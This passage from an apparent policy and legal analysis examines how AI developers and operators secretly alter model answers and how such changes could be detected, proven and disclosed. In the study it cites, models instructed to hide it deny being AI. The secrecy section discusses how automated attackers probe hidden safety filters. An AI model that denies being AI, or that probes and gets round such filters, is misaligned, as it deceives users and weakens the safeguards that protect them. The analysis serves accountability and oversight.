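Testers could calculate both figures because Anthropic marked the switches. The hidden safeguard would have left them with a single mixed score. A score can also come from a configuration that few customers use. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its index with 64.9 points. It tested the model before release at maximum effort, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A subscriber on a lower setting would need a comparable test before arguing that her service fell short of that score.

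### From a test result to a legal case

A test result does not directly show whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, the usual standard in American civil cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 services secretly switch models, and an auditor checks them all with the fingerprinting method. At the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, the auditor would flag about 48 of the 50, but also about 28 of the 950 honest services. A flagged service would therefore have about a 62% chance of having switched models, which only just meets the standard. A second failed test would raise this to about 98% if the errors were random, but a service that failed because of an innocent difference in settings would probably fail every time.

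Under the EU conformity rules, the burden of proof moves to the seller once a subscriber shows a defect. A well-designed comparison using 300 questions might be enough to show one.

The company's own records would remove most of the uncertainty. Before it sues, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order the largest platforms and search engines to give it access to their databases and algorithms. A private plaintiff in the United States usually gets internal documents only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so the plaintiff first needs outside evidence that makes the claim plausible.

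| Case | Best outside test | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A: shortened prompts | Plant marked sentences throughout a lease and ask the assistant to list them | The text that the operator sent to the developer |
| B: hidden safety filter | Compare contracts with and without the suspected subject | The filter's log of flagged requests |
| C: less computation | Repeat a benchmark, or compare new answers with old ones | The dated history of the model's settings |
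| D: sponsored advice | Put the same questions directly to the developer's model | The rewritten prompts and the sponsor's contract |

A single subscriber can run the test for Case A. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists shortened prompts among the hidden behaviors that auditors should check for. If the operator deletes a random third of each lease, the chance that ten planted sentences all survive is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. An operator could pass this test and still cut text from ordinary requests if its software keeps whatever seems relevant to the question.

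Investigators may have to act fast, because if a company deletes conversations after a month, the weakened answers may be gone before anyone suspects a change. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, so a plaintiff's lawyer would normally write early to demand this. Records of settings probably last longer, because engineers need them and they contain no private conversations. An internal test showing that accuracy fell after the change would be especially damaging, because it would prove both the decline and the company's knowledge of it.

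A class action also needs evidence that applies to the whole class. In federal court, a class seeking money has to show that common questions outweigh individual ones. Case C suits a class action because the developer made a single change that applied to every subscriber. In Case A the practice is common but the harm falls mainly on people with long contracts, so the class's lawyers would probably argue that everyone overpaid for the same reduced service. Case B would be hard to bring as a class action because the harm depends on what each of the 600 answers concerned and what the person did with it.

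Statistics can help a class more than they help a single member, because a class can rely on the total number of extra mistakes without identifying each one. The Supreme Court accepted a similar approach in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), when it let workers at a meat plant use average times from a sample to prove unpaid work. The employer had not kept records of each worker's time.

### Proof from the server

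A company could also prove which model it ran by using a zero-knowledge proof. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and then attaches a mathematical certificate to an answer. The certificate shows that those weights produced the answer, without revealing them. These proofs still take a lot of computation. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. At five minutes each, proofs for the assistant's 2 million monthly requests would keep about 230 machines running around the clock.

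Spot checks would need far fewer machines. If the developer had to record every answer first and then prove a random 1% of them, two or three machines would be enough. Spot checks would also work on Case B, where nearly every outside audit fails. The sample would include about six of the 600 weakened answers, and the chance that it would include none is about 1 in 400. This works only if the developer can't predict which answers it will have to prove.

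Trusted hardware adds less overhead. The model runs in a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. On a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the server's output by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. The wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the AI company would have to adopt the system voluntarily or under a court order or settlement.

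In a third approach, an auditor reruns a request on a trusted copy of the model with the same random choices. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with tests that only compare the overall pattern of answers. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the auditor access to the weights or run the check itself.

These proofs cover only the part of the service they measure. If the check includes the serving software as well as the weights, it can expose a quantized model or an added steering vector. The operators in Cases A and D would still pass, because they change the prompt before it reaches the developer. To expose them, the user would need a signed copy of the text the model received, which she could compare with what she typed.

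## Who should tell the user: the operator or the developer

Users would not need statistical tests to discover an alteration if a company told them about it. When one company is both developer and operator, that company clearly should tell them. When they are separate, the developer may know about a change but have no contact with the user, while the operator may deal with the user every day without knowing about it. Each can claim that telling the user was the other's job.

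### Four ways to place the duty

The law could place the duty to tell the user on the company that made the change, the one that knows about it, the one that made the promise to the user, or the one that can most easily tell the user.

| Test | Case A: shortened prompts | Case B: hidden safety filter | Case C: less computation | Case D: sponsored advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | Operator | Developer | Developer | Operator |
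| Who knows about it | Operator | Developer | Developer | Operator |
| Who made the promise | Operator | Mainly the operator | Mainly the operator | Operator |
| Who can tell the user most cheaply | Operator | Both together | Both together | Operator |

In Cases A and D, the operator rewrites the prompts itself, so under every test the operator should tell the user. The tests conflict only when the developer acts alone.

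Placing the duty on the company that made the change seems fairest. It also gives the right incentive, since a developer that has to announce a cut might decide against it. But the developer in Cases B and C doesn't have the subscribers' email addresses. It could add a notice to each answer, but many operators feed answers into software that requires a fixed format, and an unexpected sentence could break that software.

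The knowledge test also points to the developer, but it gives operators a reason to avoid finding out. An operator that never looks at the data the developer returns could truthfully say it knew nothing. Lawmakers usually deal with this by including what a company should have known, which works if the developer has sent a warning. Without one, operators would have to audit the model themselves. If 5,000 operators each ran a 300-question test monthly, they would ask 1.5 million questions a month to learn what the developer could have told them in one email, and they would still miss the filter in Case B.

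Under the promise test, the operator has to tell subscribers, because it named the model on its website and took their money. American deception law and the EU's conformity rules mostly work this way, which is why the operator in Case C has to refund a tenant for a cut it didn't make. But an operator can't announce a change it doesn't know about. The test may still help, since operators that face claims have a reason to demand information from developers, though a small firm that accepts a developer's standard terms has little power to do so.

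The cost test follows the law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. To notify a subscriber in Case B, someone has to know which answers the filter weakened and someone has to put a message on the screen. The developer can identify the answers and the operator can display the message, each at almost no cost, so the cheapest arrangement requires both companies.

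### Supplying the means to deceive

Under the FTC's "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company that gives others the means to mislead the public violates Section 5, even if it never deals with consumers itself.

The FTC applied the theory to Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the agency alleged that Rytr had given subscribers the means to post false reviews, and Rytr accepted an order banning it from selling any review-writing service. The agency cancelled the order on December 22, 2025, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

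The FTC explained in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that it and the courts had accepted this theory of supplier liability in at least three situations. A supplier may give sellers deceptive marketing material, sell something inherently deceptive, or know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break Section 5. Rytr's service had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit, and the original complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review. Chairman Ferguson, who dissented from the 2024 order, had warned that the agency's reasoning would also condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers".

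A developer whose customers shorten prompts or sell favorable answers to a sponsor is in roughly Rytr's position. The developer's model has many honest uses, so the theory would not apply to the developer in Cases A and D unless it had reason to know what the operator was doing.

Case C fits the theory much better. Suppose the developer gives operators a fact sheet with a test score of 88%, which they copy onto their websites, and then moves everyone to a configuration that scores 80%. The operators are now misleading customers with the developer's own material. The developer can also read those websites, so the FTC could show knowledge more easily than with Rytr. The developer's best reply is that the fact sheet was accurate when supplied. The FTC would have to argue that leaving the old score in circulation after the change amounts to supplying a false one.

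The Rytr decision shows how the present commissioners read the law, but it does not bind courts. Two commissioners issued it with Rytr's consent, and a later majority could return to the broader view. The theory also assigns blame only after the fact, although a developer that promptly told operators about each cut would have a good defense.

### Warnings that pass through someone else

Product law has dealt for decades with manufacturers who never meet the people their products might injure. Under the American learned-intermediary rule, a maker of prescription drugs can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. Courts have made exceptions where no doctor assesses each patient, as in some mass vaccination programs, and New Jersey's highest court made another in 1999 for drugs advertised directly to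 patients.

Suppliers of components and raw materials have a similar defense. In 2016 the California Supreme Court ruled against a company that had supplied asbestos to a pipe manufacturer, but held that a supplier can rely on its direct customer to warn end users. The supplier must have warned that customer, or the customer must already know of the danger, and in either case the reliance must be real and reasonable.

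Operators are a poor match for doctors, though developers might want to make the comparison. A doctor has medical training and chooses a treatment for one person, whereas an operator's software passes along thousands of answers that nobody at the company reads. Many developers also advertise to the public, as the drug makers in New Jersey did. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the rule protects a drug maker only if it adequately warned the doctor, and the developers in Cases B and C told the operator nothing.

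The maker of the finished product can also have a duty to warn. In a 2019 maritime case about ship equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies, the US Supreme Court held that the equipment maker had to warn if it knew, or had reason to know, that the combination was likely to be dangerous and that users would not realize it. The Court thought the maker of the whole product was often better placed to warn than the maker of a part. Under the same reasoning, an operator would have to pass on any warning it receives from the developer.

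These rules apply mainly when someone is injured, so they would help the patient whose assistant didn't mention a drug interaction, but not a subscriber who only got worse answers about her lease.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act divides duties among the companies involved in an AI system. It treats the developer as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that the provider of an AI system is whoever offers it under its own name or brand. The contract-review operator is therefore a system provider. People who use a system for work are "deployers", which includes the freelance engineer in Case B but not a tenant checking her own lease.

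Article 53 requires the developer to give system providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page fits the developers in Cases B and C quite well, because a filter that weakens answers is a limitation and an eight-point drop in accuracy changes what the model can do. But the Act's list of minimum contents includes items such as the model's architecture, license and release date, not changes in accuracy. The article also protects trade secrets, and the information goes to the operator, which has no duty under Article 53 to pass it on to the user.

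Article 50 requires operators to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. This marking duty has covered new systems since August 2, 2026 and older ones since December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most organizations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

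EU law now requires companies to attach a software-readable label to nearly everything their models write. The label shows that an AI system produced or manipulated the content, but not which model wrote it or whether a company weakened that model's answer. Adding these facts to the data returned with an answer would be technically much easier than attaching the label.

Article 25 comes closest to requiring companies to share information about particular changes, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing what information and help it will provide. The July 2026 amendments also cover a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure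 modes, unless the provider had clearly specified that its system was not for high-risk use. The rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, more than a year later than planned, according to the National Law Review.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways to organize this exchange. Every supplier could report directly to the company that offers the high-risk system, or each could report to its own customer, which would pass the information on. Schnurr prefers the second, because the company offering the system may not know all the suppliers, and a supplier may not know where its model ends up. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in limiting such duties. The practical point is still sound, because an operator that buys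 a model through a cloud service or a relay may have no contract with the developer.

However, a chain fails if one company in it keeps quiet, and Schnurr notes that Article 25 barely covers what suppliers further up owe each other. On his reading, the parties can't waive the article's central duty by contract once it applies, but they can agree on how to fulfil it.

### Colorado's revised law

Colorado has the most detailed American rules on how a developer's knowledge should reach a consumer. The governor signed the current version of the state's AI act on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The FTC criticized the earlier act for pressuring companies to change truthful answers, but these rules in the new act mostly require companies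 to disclose information.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or access to government services. The developer must notify each business that uses the system about any "material update". That includes a change to model parameters or default settings if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect performance for the system's intended use. Case C nearly fits this description. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each business directly that they exist.

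The business then has to tell the consumer, in general terms before it uses the system and in more detail within 30 days of an unfavorable decision. Suppose a Denver company screens rental applicants with an AI system, and the developer cuts the system's computation in March. The developer has to tell the company. An applicant rejected in April can ask the company for the system's name, version number and developer. She would not automatically learn about the cut, but she would know which version to ask about. Both companies must keep relevant records for at least three years.

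The screening company owes her this information only to the extent that the developer supplied it. A company that withholds a trade secret must say that it is withholding something. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay damages for the other's part in illegal discrimination. In such lawsuits, courts will divide fault between the companies in proportion to each one's share, whereas the original act imposed joint liability, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

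The law would not help subscribers to the contract-review assistant, which answers their questions and makes no decisions about them. It excludes chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody markets them for these important decisions and a usage policy forbids using them that way. It also excludes the maker of a component if someone built it into a system used for such decisions without the maker's actual knowledge. As under Article 25, a developer can avoid much of the burden by declaring that its model isn't meant for such uses. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in most cases must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem.

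### A duty in two layers

A rule for undisclosed alteration could combine these approaches. A developer that deliberately alters a response would have to attach a machine-readable mark, and the operator would have to show the user a notice based on it. Neither could use a contract to avoid its duty. Any cloud service or relay between them would have to pass on the mark unchanged.

| Case | What the developer does | What the user sees |
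|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because it changed nothing | "This answer is based on part of your lease" |
| B | Marks each of the 600 answers | "A safety filter limited this answer. Check it elsewhere." |
| C | Notifies operators of the cut in advance and puts a new version number in every response | One dated message about the change |
| D | Nothing | A "sponsored" label on each paid recommendation, with the sponsor's name |

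An operator would not have to notify the user if it received an unmarked answer and had no other reason to suspect a change. It might still owe refunds under the EU conformity rules, but could more easily recover them from the developer, whose failure to send the mark would be a clear breach. A developer that sent the mark would not be responsible if the operator deleted it, unless the developer had reason to know that the operator did this regularly.

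A dishonest developer could leave out the mark. The rule would still help, because the FTC or a court would no longer have to decide whether a model's name implies a steady level of quality. The developer's own records would show the unmarked alteration, which would be enough to prove a violation.

The developer's duty to mark answers has to be mandatory, as Schnurr thinks the Article 25 duty already is. Some economists would leave marking to contracts, on the theory that operators who valued marks would pay developers to supply them. But the benefit of a mark goes mostly to the user, who isn't a party to the contract. If a developer offered 20% off to operators that accepted unmarked answers, many would take it and their subscribers would never know. Operators also can't easily check that a developer is marking everything it should.

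### Fallback notices in practice

Anthropic already does much of the developer's part for the Claude models that use filters. Its *Refusals and fallback* describes the refusal codes and switch records that operators get from its API in a form software can read. A refusal usually has a category, such as hacking, biology or the development of competing AI models, and a switch record shows which model declined, which took over, and why. Anthropic now marks its once-hidden safeguard in the same way, so marking such a filter is feasible.

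Other companies' software can use these marks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same refusal code for operators that use Claude through its service. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built support for refusals and fallbacks into its testing tool.

The marks in the response have gaps, however. For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model. Those responses still name the model that answered, but they don't contain the record of the switch, because no model declined the request. An operator whose software looked only for that record would tell the user about the first substitute answer but not the later ones. Sometimes the refusal category is empty, so the operator can't give a reason. The marks also cover only what the filters do, so if a developer compressed the model, the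 response would carry the same name as before.

Outside Anthropic's own apps, whether the user sees any of this depends on the operator. The filters also check files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The freelance engineer, whose contract describes chip designs, would need to know this to understand why she got a notice.

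### Why the model can't be trusted to do it

Training the model to tell users about an alteration might seem simpler, because the notice would then appear in every product built on it. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of disclosure, whether models say they are AI when a user asks. They tested six text models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with 20 versions of the question and 35 system prompts, and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model.

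With an ordinary assistant prompt, most models nearly always disclosed that they were AI. With a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. When the prompt also included an instruction never to disclose this, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. The researchers then added an instruction to always disclose it when asked, but the rate stayed below 25%.

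An operator can therefore stop this kind of disclosure with one sentence. The models in the study were not the newest and each conversation had only one question, so current models might do better. But alteration is harder for a model to report than its own identity, because its prompt doesn't mention that a developer has quantized it or cut its computation.

Gausen and colleagues instead want developers to build disclosure more firmly into models, because operators can leave out on-screen labels. That is a fair criticism of the operator's part of the two-layer duty. But an operator that deletes a mark has broken a specific rule, and the developer's logs would show that the developer sent the mark. Their approach may still be useful for voice assistants on the phone, where there is no screen, and as a backup when a user asks directly whether something has changed.

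### The case for secrecy

The most serious objection, raised by Anthropic, is that notices help attackers probe a filter. Hiding the filter makes this harder, because an attacker can't tell from one answer whether the filter weakened it. If each check took 34 questions, an automated attack that normally takes 5,000 attempts would need 170,000 requests. That would hinder an attacker, although a patient one could still succeed.

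An attacker also has to know the right answers to notice the wrong ones, so secretly altering answers works best on questions the person asking can't check, such as how to make a dangerous substance. Innocent people are also most exposed on these questions, because they can't check the answers either. A patient who asks what dose is dangerous is as easy to fool as a poisoner, and more likely to act on the answer in good faith.

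A developer can make probing harder without deceiving anyone. It could tell users that the assistant won't help, but not which word triggered the filter. It could also suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger filters. That would probably work better than Anthropic's practice of charging for some refusals, because at two cents each, 5,000 refusals cost an attacker only $100.

For some rare dangers, even this may reveal too much. Colorado does not require disclosures that would compromise cybersecurity or fraud-prevention programs required by law, but that exception would not cover a filter that a developer adopted voluntarily. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give their most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of their customers. The law could likewise require a developer that wanted to keep a filter secret to show a regulator how many requests the filter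 flags, how many of those are innocent, and why a visible filter failed. This exception would cover only developers with evidence that they need secrecy, whereas a general right to secrecy would protect any company that cited safety.

### Fatigue, trade secrets and uncertainty

Most alterations would produce few notices. This matters because people stop reading notices they see too often, as Gausen and colleagues acknowledge about labels on AI services. In Case B the filter affects about one answer in 3,300, so a subscriber who asks 20 questions a month would see a notice about once every 14 years. Case C needs only a single message sent to everyone.

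Case A is the difficult one because the operator shortens every prompt. Users would soon ignore a notice beside every answer, so the duty to disclose should cover only significant changes, such as leaving out part of the user's document. Developers would also need a threshold for small adjustments, perhaps a one-point drop in measured accuracy. They could get around it by making eight cuts of just under a point each, so accuracy should be compared with the last level the company disclosed, not with the previous week's.

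Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A company can disclose that an answer used less computation without explaining how it made the reduction. Naming a substitute model could reveal which supplier an operator uses, and frequent notices might show competitors when a developer is short of chips. An operator could keep the supplier's name confidential and still tell the user that a less capable model had answered. Colorado's requirement to disclose that information is missing would also work here.

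Companies also don't always know why their answers got worse. Anthropic, for example, took weeks to trace the decline of Claude Code. A duty to explain every drop in quality would be impossible to meet, so the mark should record only what the company did, such as lowering the effort setting, and not its effect. A company that later discovered a fault would have to report it then. Colorado's phrase "reasonably should know" would prevent a developer from avoiding the duty by never testing its changes.

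### One general notice or one each time

A company might prefer to announce once that it sometimes limits answers for safety or cost. Whether that is enough depends on whether users can tell from the announcement if their own request is affected.

A general notice can work in Case C, because the cut affects everyone and a dated message gives each subscriber all she needs to decide whether to stay. It can also work in Case A if it is specific enough. If the notice reads "The assistant reads only the first ten pages," a tenant with a six-page lease knows it doesn't affect her, and one with a 30-page lease knows to paste in the rest. Neither can tell from "We may shorten documents" whether her lease will be cut. In Case D, a statement that some recommendations are paid for doesn't identify which ones, so the operator has to label each paid recommendation.

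General notice fails most clearly in Case B. If the freelance engineer learns only that a filter weakens three answers in 10,000, her estimate of the risk of a wrong answer should rise from 10% to about 10.03%. She would be right to ignore so small a difference, and would then sign the contract. If the notice appeared beside the answer, she would learn that hers is one of the 600.

A developer with a strong case for secrecy could delay the individual notice instead of replacing it with a general one. If it told users a day later, an attacker who had to wait for each result before trying again would need more than 13 years to make 5,000 attempts, though running many attempts at once would take much less time. The engineer would usually still find out in time to have a lawyer read the contract, but a patient deciding whether to take a pill tonight would not, so for medical questions the notice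 would have to come with the answer.
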